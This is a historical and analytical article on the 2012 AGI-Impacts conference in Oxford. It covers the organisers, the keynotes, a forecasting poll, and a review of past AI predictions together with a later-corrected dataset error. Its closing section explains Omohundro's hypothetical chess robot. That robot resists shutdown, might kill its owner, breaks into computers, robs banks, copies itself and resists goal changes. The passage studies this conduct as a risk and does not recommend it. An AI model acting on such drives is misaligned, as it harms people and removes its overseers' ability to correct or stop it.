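# AGI-Impacts 2012: the Oxford conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence

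## How the conference came about, who took part and what followed

AGI-Impacts was a conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University held it at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. It ran together with AGI-12, the fifth conference on Artificial General Intelligence, where researchers trying to build such systems presented technical work from 8 to 11 December. FHI called the joint event Winter Intelligence.

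Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with broad intellectual ability at or above the human level. It was a minority interest in 2012, when almost all AI research went into systems that did one kind of task. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity early or destroy its long-term potential. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It might produce a general intelligence by copying one instead of designing one.

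*Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014), the editorial that introduces the published papers, gives the organisers' reasons for worrying. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, was one of the two academic organisers. In his view, human intelligence is not a natural ceiling, progress in AI seems to be speeding up, and intelligent machines would speed it up further. If this leads to machines far more capable than people, people may lose control of their own future. Müller did not think anyone had to believe AGI was close to take this seriously. He argued that a passenger who learned that a plane had a 3% chance of crashing would get off, so even a 3% chance of human extinction is enough to justify research. That seems right, but the 3% is only an illustration, and the analogy doesn't help estimate the real probability.

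### FHI, the AGI community and the Singularity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study big-picture questions about humanity's future. The institute spent much of its early effort on the ethics of human enhancement, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and AI was not yet its main subject. FHI began to shift towards AI in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It organised AGI-Impacts through its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 and brought in Müller.

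The AGI community had nearly the opposite starting point. Its researchers wanted AI to return to its founders' aim of building thinking machines. The organisers of AGI-12 write in *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, an entry in PhilEvents' calendar of philosophy events, that this problem turned out to be very hard, that most of the field settled for "narrow AI", and that the time had come to return to the original problem. According to Müller, people in this community think that existing approaches are in principle good enough to get there in the foreseeable future. It is notable that they wanted a conference about the dangers of AGI, since AGI was the goal of their careers.

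The Singularity Institute, in California, had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI smarter than humans was an existential risk. It had spent most of those years building a movement through an annual conference (the Singularity Summit) and the web forum LessWrong. It played a fairly small part in AGI-Impacts. It paid for a prize, and one of its researchers gave a talk.

### Organising the event

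The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had already held one Winter Intelligence conference, on 14 to 17 January 2011, at two other Oxford colleges. FHI's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a meeting between philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, with questions as broad as what holds our experiences together. Sandberg remembers it more narrowly, as FHI's first conference explicitly focused on AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company, gave a talk, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants. Sandberg and Bostrom took an informal poll there, which they report in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) says 35 people, or 41%, responded, which implies a small event of about 85 people.

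The 2012 event differed mainly in its partner. Müller credits the AGI community with initiating the connection between the two conferences, though he does not say who made the first approach. He also thanks its members for their openness to questions of security. The other evidence on record is consistent with his account but does not prove it. AGI-12 registrants got into AGI-Impacts free, and Ben Goertzel, who opened AGI-12, advertised both conferences to the AGI mailing list.

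In the call for papers, the organisers asked how to predict the impact of intelligent and superintelligent machines, and how to combine computer science, mathematics and philosophy to estimate it. They asked which lines of research to pursue and which to avoid. They also wanted methods for making advanced AI safe and predictable, and asked whether a rigorous study of how to control AGI could lead to security protocols that people could implement. Another question was how to ensure scientific rigour in a field where nobody can yet run the relevant experiments.

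Authors had until 31 August 2012 to send an abstract of 400 to 800 words. Müller counts 39 submissions, of which the organisers accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. Because the call asked for abstracts, the reviewers were probably judging those more than finished papers.

Bostrom and Müller led the academic side, with support from Armstrong, Sandberg, the philosopher Toby Ord and others on the programme committee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran the practical side, helped by Alexandre Erler, Dewey and Armstrong. The sources differ on the sponsors. Müller thanks the European Network for Cognitive Systems, Interaction and Robotics and Saving Homo Sapiens. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, a listing from before the event, instead gives AISB, a British society for AI research, and "AGI". Müller was an organiser and wrote after the event, so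 his list is probably the better record of who paid. The two bodies in the listing may have endorsed the conference without funding it.

AGI-Impacts overlapped with AGI-12, although the organisers had announced it as following AGI-12. Its two sessions were both in the afternoon, so people could attend AGI-12 in the morning and then discuss the risks of AGI. On Monday 10 December it started at 1:45, after a morning of AGI-12 tutorials, one of them by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. On Tuesday it started at 1:30, after an AGI-12 session on neuroscience and a late-morning discussion, led by Goertzel and Joscha Bach, of whether the field could agree on a common roadmap for developing AGI.

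The number of participants is uncertain. In the 2014 editorial, Müller gives about 150 for the main AGI meeting, AGI-12, and says the vast majority of them also attended AGI-Impacts. Müller and Bostrom, describing their poll of participants, count 111 people, 7 of whom came only for AGI-Impacts. Müller contributed to both figures but does not explain the difference. The lower one is probably more reliable, because the pollsters emailed each participant an individual link and so must have worked from a list. Under either figure, the great majority of the audience had come for AGI-12, and most of those people did technical work.

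### The keynotes and the safety prize

The joint publicity listed all six keynote speakers together. Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact*, for instance, has a single list that begins with the two who spoke at AGI-Impacts. The speakers were divided between the two conferences as follows:

| Speaker | Conference | Title or subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | AGI-Impacts | Security and trust |
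| Steve Omohundro, founder of Self-Aware Systems | AGI-Impacts | Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good |
| Margaret Boden, University of Sussex | AGI-12 | Creativity and AGI |
| David Hanson, Hanson Robotics | AGI-12 | Open source genius machines who care |
| Angelo Cangelosi, University of Plymouth | AGI-12 | From Sensorimotor Intelligence to Symbols |
| Nick Bostrom, FHI | AGI-12 | The Superintelligence Control Problem |

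The AGI-12 titles come from the advance programme. Müller, writing afterwards, mentions Boden, Bostrom and Cangelosi as speakers at the main conference, but not Hanson.

Schneier presented the theory of a book published that year, *Liars and Outliers*. It starts from the observation that everyone trusts millions of strangers, organisations and systems every day and hardly notices, as Schneier (2013) told another audience a few months later in *Trust, Security, and Society*. Any system of trust also rewards those who abuse it, so a society has to keep these defectors from destroying the cooperation they live off. In a post collected under *Entries Tagged "Liars and Outliers"*, Schneier writes that societies do this through innate morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technologies. Laws and technologies scale better than morals and reputation, which are informal. Müller reports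 that Schneier concluded at Oxford that security needs to mature into a wider discipline that depends on establishing and maintaining trust, and that many actors undermine this trust, including agents of the state.

The connection to AGI is less obvious, and Müller does not record Schneier making it. One possible connection is that a machine might have no innate morals and no care for its reputation, leaving only laws and technical constraints to restrain it. But that is an extrapolation from the book, and Schneier's keynote did not become a paper against which to check it.

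Omohundro's keynote was much closer to the announced theme. He argued that even a chess-playing robot could become dangerous if its goals were too simple. On the page for the talk, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2012) calls AGI-Impacts the first conference on its subject.

Much of the discussion of safety took place outside AGI-Impacts. On the opening day of AGI-12, Bostrom gave the talk on controlling a superintelligence. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had two papers on safe AI design in an ordinary AGI-12 session, alongside talks on robot language and errors of judgment. AGI-12's neuroscience session also included papers on brain simulation.

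The prize shows the same overlap. The Singularity Institute offered $1,000, as the 2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper, for exceptional research on "how to develop safe architectures or goals" for AGI. Contributions to either conference could win. Attendees were eligible according to the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* page, and presenters according to PhilEvents' *CFP*, but the difference hardly matters because the award was for a paper or contribution. Hibbard won with "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", one of the two AGI-12 papers. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports both the award and Hibbard's appointment as one of the institute's four new research associates. It does not date the appointment, so it is unclear whether Hibbard already had a tie to the institute when it gave the prize.

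The institute's speaker at AGI-Impacts, Carl Shulman, asked whether people could use untrusted brain emulations to help make trustworthy ones.

### The papers in print

FHI released videos of some of the talks. The LessWrong post *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* lists five, by Armstrong, Omohundro, Sandberg, Shulman and Miles Brundage, whose talk was on the limits of machine ethics. Adam Ford, who recorded material at the conference, also published interviews, including one with Schneier.

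The special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* that the organisers had promised for 2013 came out in 2014, edited by Müller. It contains nine of the 13 possible contributions, which were the 11 accepted papers and the two AGI-Impacts keynotes. These nine had met the deadline and passed a further review by Müller, who also ran the texts through plagiarism software. Schneier's keynote and Shulman's talk are not included. Hibbard's prize paper, which the Singularity Institute judged best on safety, is also missing because it belonged to AGI-12.

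The call had invited work on AGI's effects in general, good and bad. Most of the submissions were about risks, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the issue.

In the editorial, Müller acknowledged that nobody knew what form general AI would take, and that most proposals for controlling it assumed an agent with goals, rather like a person. He doubted whether rigorous work was possible yet and worried that the results might look "more like theological speculation than like science". He went ahead because he thought cautious progress was better than none.

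"Singularity" was then a popular word for a sudden transformation brought about by machine intelligence. Müller also noted that none of the authors in the issue used it to describe the future of AI, and that only one of the submissions had it in the title or subtitle. He took this as a sign that academics were abandoning the word because they had come to associate it with techno-optimism and the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The exception was the philosopher David Chalmers, who had published a much-discussed paper on the singularity in 2010. The evidence is thin, though, because the organisers had not used the word in their questions to authors, and people who submit to a conference tend to pick up its terms.

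Müller also mentions in this connection that the Singularity Institute had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute itself attributed the change to a business deal rather than academic fashion. According to MIRI (2013), another organisation, Singularity University, bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed as part of the deal to change its name so that nobody would confuse the two.

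In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) reports about 20,000 downloads of the special issue from the journal's site in the first year, and three of its papers were among the journal's five most downloaded. The publishers suggested turning the issue into a book, and all nine papers reappear in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* with two new chapters. Dewey wrote one on strategies against a very fast rise to superintelligence. In the other, Mark Bishop argues that machines will never reach superintelligence, because they lack consciousness and understanding, and that people should worry about military uses of AI instead. Bishop is the only contributor to use the word "singularity", and he uses it to criticise the idea.

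In the book's editorial, Müller presents it as the first edited volume on the risks of AI, coming out of the first conference on them. Whether the book was the first depends on what one counts, since *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection Müller cites, covered some of the same ground in 2012. The claim about the conference is easier to accept if it means the first one wholly about risks from AI, because FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk had included AI among several dangers.

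### What became of the series, and how people remember it

Someone writing for FHI commented under the LessWrong post on the videos that there would be no Winter Intelligence conference in winter 2013 because the institute was busy with new projects. FHI expected to keep holding them every two years, though this wasn't "set in stone". There seems to have been no third conference, as Sandberg's account of FHI's AI conferences lists none after the second in December 2012. FHI did host another AI conference in Oxford in September 2013, on the philosophy and theory of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker. After that, the Future of Life Institute organised the larger meetings. An open letter on research priorities for beneficial AI was circulated at its conference in Puerto Rico on 3 to 5 January 2015, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists as "The Future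 of AI: Opportunities and Challenges".

Not everything that came soon after AGI-Impacts began with it. Bostrom had been working on *Superintelligence* since 2009, and participants at the 2011 conference had already seen a draft. In the same month as AGI-Impacts, the Singularity Institute announced in its newsletter that it was turning from building a movement to doing research, under the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It explained that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, and that it had just sold its Summit and handed its work on rationality training to a separate organisation. The newsletter mentions AGI-Impacts only as the occasion for the prize and for Shulman's talk. Sandberg records that FHI took part in the Puerto Rico conference but doesn't link that conference to the 2012 event.

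Participants have left little comment on the conference beyond Müller's and Omohundro's claims that it was the first of its kind. *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013), from Kornai's institute in Budapest, SZTAKI, describes it as a subconference of Winter Intelligence and mentions the paper the institute's group gave there on bounding the impact of AGI. Sandberg, who spoke at AGI-Impacts, wrote a history of FHI after the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring, and later decided not to renew staff contracts. Sandberg calls the 2008 conference on catastrophic risk "an important milestone" and the Puerto Rico meeting "influential", and credits Müller with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences as a whole. In the passage on those conferences, Sandberg spends two sentences on AGI-Impacts, covering when it took place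 and what it succeeded, and does not assess its importance.

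## Forecasts: the poll of participants and the review of past predictions

About ten days after the Oxford meeting, Müller and Bostrom emailed its participants a short questionnaire about when machines would match people and whether that would turn out well. They put the same questions to three other groups between November 2012 and May 2013, so the participants' answers can be compared with those of other people who worked on AI. One of the conference papers was about whether such forecasts should be trusted.

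### The poll

The milestone in the poll was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because people already associated "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" with particular camps. They later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most". A machine could do most professions on a list and still be unable to do the jobs most people have.

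The poll went to four groups. In the Oxford group, 72 of 111 people replied. Among participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki, 43 of 88 replied. The other two groups were the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, where 26 of about 250 members replied, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, of whom 29 replied.

Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. They also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

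| | Oxford group | Most-cited researchers | All four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of HLMI (median year) | 2065 | 2070 | 2075 |
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 90% | 50% | 75% |
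| Existential catastrophe (mean) | 24% | 8% | 18% |

The two groups disagreed more about what would follow HLMI than about when it would arrive. Their median years for HLMI were at most ten years apart, but the Oxford group thought superintelligence almost certain within 30 years of it, while the most-cited researchers thought this about as likely as not. The Oxford group considered catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited researchers did, but it also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%). The most-cited researchers favoured the milder "on balance good" (40%). People who expect superintelligence soon after HLMI will naturally expect larger effects, good or bad.

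Müller and Bostrom's last question asked about the long-run impact of HLMI, but they report the answers as views on superintelligence. This matters a good deal for the most-cited researchers, many of whom may have been judging a world with HLMI but no superintelligence. Most of the Oxford group expected HLMI to lead to superintelligence, so the mismatch hardly matters for their answers.

The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thought. In the Oxford group, the mean year for a 50% chance was 2073, 33 years later than the median. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012 but could choose one as late as 5000, so extreme answers could only raise the mean. In a group of 72, one person who answered 5000 instead of 2040 would raise the mean by about 41 years and might not move the median at all.

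The medians are too early because they leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only seven people (4.1%) did so for a 50% chance of HLMI, but 28 (16.5%) did for a 90% chance. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for the 90% question falls about 60% of the way through the dated answers, and is probably later than the reported 2075.

The pooled figures also depend heavily on the Oxford group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies (about 42%). The pooled median is 2040, the same as the Oxford median, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. Averaging the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces 2047. Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each, so the 170 replies may come from fewer than 170 people.

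Respondents also chose which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, ticking as many as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The most general AI systems since then have come from combining the last three, none of which a majority chose. The groups mostly agreed, except about whole brain emulation, which was ticked by 46% of the Oxford group and none of the most-cited researchers.

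### Who chose to answer

People who think HLMI is impossible or a confused idea may not bother to answer a questionnaire about when it will arrive. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to answer. He told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time, and that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored "the failure of all work in AI".

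Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether other non-respondents felt the same. They picked 11 at random from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited researchers, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two most-cited researchers expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, while the Thessaloniki participant's date for a 50% chance of HLMI was earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they admit the sample is tiny. A bigger weakness is that the check could not include people like Dreyfus, who would refuse a second time.

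They didn't check the Oxford group because it seemed "already biased in the opposite direction". Earlier surveys support this. At the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference, 35 respondents gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. At the 2009 AGI conference, 21 people gave 2040 for a 50% chance of a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. The Oxford group also gave 2040, so the ten-year shift between the two Winter Intelligence events probably reflects who attended more than any change of opinion.

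A broader gathering of AI researchers was far more sceptical. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. This milestone is harder than HLMI, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating everything about the mind. The difference in wording accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

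### Why experts might be bad at this

Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh explain why this distinction matters in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Armstrong and ÓhÉigeartaigh had helped organise AGI-Impacts, while Sotala, who had not, worked with the Singularity Institute.

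They define a prediction as any claim about future AI that could turn out false, and they sort predictions into four types. A timeline gives a date for a milestone. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. A plan is a claim that a particular method, such as whole brain emulation, will work. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about obstacles or about the whole field, such as the claim that AI is impossible.

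They also distinguish six methods of prediction. A causal model works from known causes to their effects, as physics does. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, and the standard example is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power. The "outside view" predicts that a case will turn out as similar cases have. The other methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

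In practice people mix methods of prediction. Someone might use Moore's law to calculate when computers will reach a certain power, and then announce that AI will arrive in that year. The prediction depends on the forecaster's judgement that this much power is enough for AI, even though it looks like a calculation.

Armstrong and colleagues draw on psychological research which found that experts' performance depends mainly on the kind of task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI has almost none of these advantages. The event will happen once, if at all, and a forecaster who names a date 30 years away waits 30 years for a single piece of feedback. They advise forecasters to divide the problem into parts and build explicit models, which tend to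 do better than the intuitions of the people who build them.

Forecasters' lack of feedback seems a good reason to distrust the dates in the Oxford poll, which asked for judgements without reasons. Collecting 170 judgements averages out individual quirks but doesn't supply the missing feedback. The argument doesn't support any other date, though, and a sceptic who is confident that HLMI is a century away has had no more feedback than anyone else.

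### The dataset and its error

Armstrong and colleagues also reviewed past predictions of AI. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a timeline. The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when those beyond 2100 were excluded. Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of the Maes-Garreau law, a supposed tendency for people to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

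These results came from an earlier paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012), which wrongly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for predictions that relied on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a person had reached a prediction. That column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper.

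So Armstrong and Sotala had actually compared predictions that appealed to expert intuition with predictions that gave some other basis. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appear in both groups, and the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were classed as non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala confirmed that he had coded the data this way and that a misunderstanding about what the coding meant had led to the false conclusion.

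The 2014 paper repeats the mistake, giving standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The mistake invalidates that comparison and the claim that both groups cluster in the same way. The dates are still widely spread, whoever counts as an expert. The psychological argument about feedback also still holds. The note now above the Singularity Institute's 2012 announcement of the first paper is too sweeping, because it attributes the paper's findings in general to a dataset error. Grace did not have time to classify everyone and redo the comparison, so the correction doesn't prove that experts predict better.

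The predictions still cluster, but less strongly. Armstrong sorted them again by group for Grace and found that 36% fell 10 to 25 years ahead. This band is wider than the original one, so a similar share is weaker evidence of clustering. The figure was 54% for AGI researchers and 47% for futurists, but only 27% for other AI researchers, 23% of whom put AI more than 75 years away. The Oxford group's median of 2040, 28 years ahead, was just outside the band.

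Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, biased samples and repeated predictions by the same person, which left 65 of the 95. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date for predictions made since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. One group had only 13 people and the other 16, but the gap is in the same direction as in the Oxford poll. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because those who volunteer a prediction often have something exciting to announce.

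The cleaned data give less support to the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, but most of them were made within 20 years of one another, and the six made before 1980 were unusually optimistic. There are too few early predictions to show that the forecast distance has stayed constant since the 1950s.

### Four famous predictions

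In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller reports that the famous predictions examined in the paper turned out to be "poor, especially the optimistic ones". The paper's own assessment is less harsh. It covers five cases, including Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems, which it finds stronger as a warning than as a forecast.

Müller's description fits the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. Its organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They were badly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues think this would have been the most credible forecast available. The organisers had built computers and programming languages, divided the problem sensibly, and had a record of solving problems that looked similar. Their mistake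 was to assume they could soon capture all of a concept like "abstraction" in a formal model because they understood the word informally.

Dreyfus had no such credentials when he attacked AI research in 1965. He predicted that the optimism would fade, and he saw that ambiguity and context would make human language very hard for computers. Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions "astoundingly prescient". He went too far when he suggested that digital computers were near their limit. The two cases weaken the case for choosing forecasters by their expertise, and they are a reason not to dismiss Dreyfus's refusal to answer the poll merely because he was an outsider. But his 2012 remark about the failure of all work in AI looks like the same overstatement he made in 1965.

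The philosopher John Searle is a stranger choice, because his "Chinese room" of 1980 wasn't meant to predict anything. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand either. Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from the intuitions behind this:

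- Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- AI built from hand-written symbols and logical rules will not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

They judged the first two correct because the field moved away from symbolic AI. That shift is good evidence for the prediction about symbolic AI, but it doesn't show that philosophy helped anyone design what came next. They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components, and it remains hard to judge. Today's systems run on ordinary digital chips, which counts against it, but they are neural networks, whose design borrows loosely from the brain.

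Kurzweil was the most optimistic of the four, and his case fits Müller's summary least well. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements, and nine volunteers judged them in random order, accepting any that had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Kurzweil rated himself much more generously, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one assessment and 127 of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement, because someone who rates himself so highly isn't learning much from his mistakes.

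Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which claims to explain the pace of both biological evolution and technology, fares worse in the review. The test is whether the law would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. It fails the test because a meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse plague could have prevented the Renaissance. Moore's law does better, since it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped computers improving while industrial civilisation carried on.

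### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish progress by "grind", which comes predictably from hard work and resources, from progress by "insight", which requires a new idea that nobody knows when to expect. A trend like Moore's law might give a reasonable date for AI if all it needs is faster computers, but if it needs several new ideas, any date should have very wide error bars.

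Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. Twelve years later, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

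*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters there are slow to update their numbers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

This supports the claim that it is hard to predict when an insight will come, and shows that it can come much sooner than forecast as well as much later. Armstrong and colleagues worried mostly about overconfident predictions that AI was near, but the same uncertainty makes it unsafe to assume that a hard problem will take a long time. The case also complicates the distinction. Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If AI systems can supply new ideas,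 at least some insight begins to depend on computing power and engineering, which people can increase deliberately. Insight may then become somewhat more predictable, though the Metaculus forecast suggests that people haven't yet learned how to predict it.

### Ted Goertzel's forecast

Ted Goertzel, who wrote the other forecasting paper in the special issue, *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, was more hopeful about learning from history. He compared six areas of applied AI: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. Progress in these areas had come mostly from narrow AI. Goertzel predicted that the next stage would require merging narrow and general approaches, because programmers wanted to move from single-function tools to software agents that could act independently in complex environments. In Müller's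 summary, that stage covers at least the next decade and more likely the next 25 years.

Goertzel's forecast looked doubtful for most of the first decade. In 2021 AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, still classed all state-of-the-art applications as narrow AI. The forecast looks much better now. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, a general-purpose model produced the mathematics and narrow, reliable software checked it, which is close to the merger Goertzel described. Rubinstein then used an AI coding agent to run an independent check of the proof, and three general-purpose models to help write an explanation for human readers.

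Goertzel was also right to stress growing computer power and data. The abstract also lists a better understanding of "the complex logic of intelligence", which has held up less well. General ability came mainly from training very large neural networks, and much less from the kind of explicit theory of the mind that many people at AGI-12 were trying to build. A comparison of six cases could suggest that narrow AI would reach limits, but it couldn't show which kind of general AI would overcome them.

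## How an agent's goals could lead to harm, and proposals to repair them

Several of the technical papers at Oxford started from the worry that a capable machine might do great harm by pursuing a harmless-looking goal, even if its reasoning is flawless. Omohundro put this worry most simply.

An agent, in these papers, is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its utility function U gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Since the agent can't be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

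EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so it gives no weight to anything that U leaves out.

### The chess robot

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, the paper from his keynote, Omohundro (2013) argues that military and economic pressures will lead designers to build roughly rational systems. A post partly excerpted from the paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), analyzes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players.

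A robot whose utility function contains only chess has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, though people often say they could always do so. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. Any action that lowers the chance of unplugging by one percentage point is then worth ten games to it. If the robot expects its owner to keep trying, it gains more by stopping the owner permanently. It could do this by killing the owner, and its utility function would not count the death as a loss.

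The same reasoning applies to resources. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. By its own measure, then, the robot should break into computers and rob banks if it expects to get away with it. It also gains by acquiring resources before others do and by making copies of itself in case one is destroyed. It would resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

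Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. He allows for exceptions, such as a defeated military system that might accept a change to its goals to avoid destruction. He proposes giving machines cooperative goals, building laws and enforcement around them, and proving mathematically that particular systems are safe.

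In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condenses the shutdown argument and reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands it easily. The logic is simple, but it applies only to a robot that has a model of the world that includes itself, can take actions that affect its own survival, and can plan well beyond the current chess game. An ordinary chess program chooses among legal moves and has no representation of a plug. The argument is therefore much more relevant to AGI than to the narrow systems of 2012.

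### A warning or a prediction?

Armstrong and colleagues review Omohundro's 2008 version of the argument and divide it into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that a generic AI design could develop these drives. They consider this nearly certain, because every step makes the machine better at achieving its goal. The strong claim is that such a design very probably would develop them, and this needs further assumptions.

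One assumption behind the strong claim is that AIs will differ from people. Many people turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational, and if an AI can have any motivation a person can, some AIs might do the same. A defender of the claim could answer that people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. That may be true, but Omohundro gives no real evidence for it.

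Omohundro also expects machines to turn themselves into utility maximisers. He relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function. Armstrong and colleagues reply that exploitable agents may lose very little in practice. People buy extended warranties, but they don't usually keep falling for the same trick until they have no money left. An agent might also decide that becoming a strict maximiser is too dangerous, because it could permanently lose any value it failed to write into the function.

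Their most important point is probably that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function, if the function can be arbitrarily complicated. So we can't predict anything about a machine from the fact that it maximises utility unless we also know what its utility function is like. Omohundro's robot is dangerous because its function is so simple.

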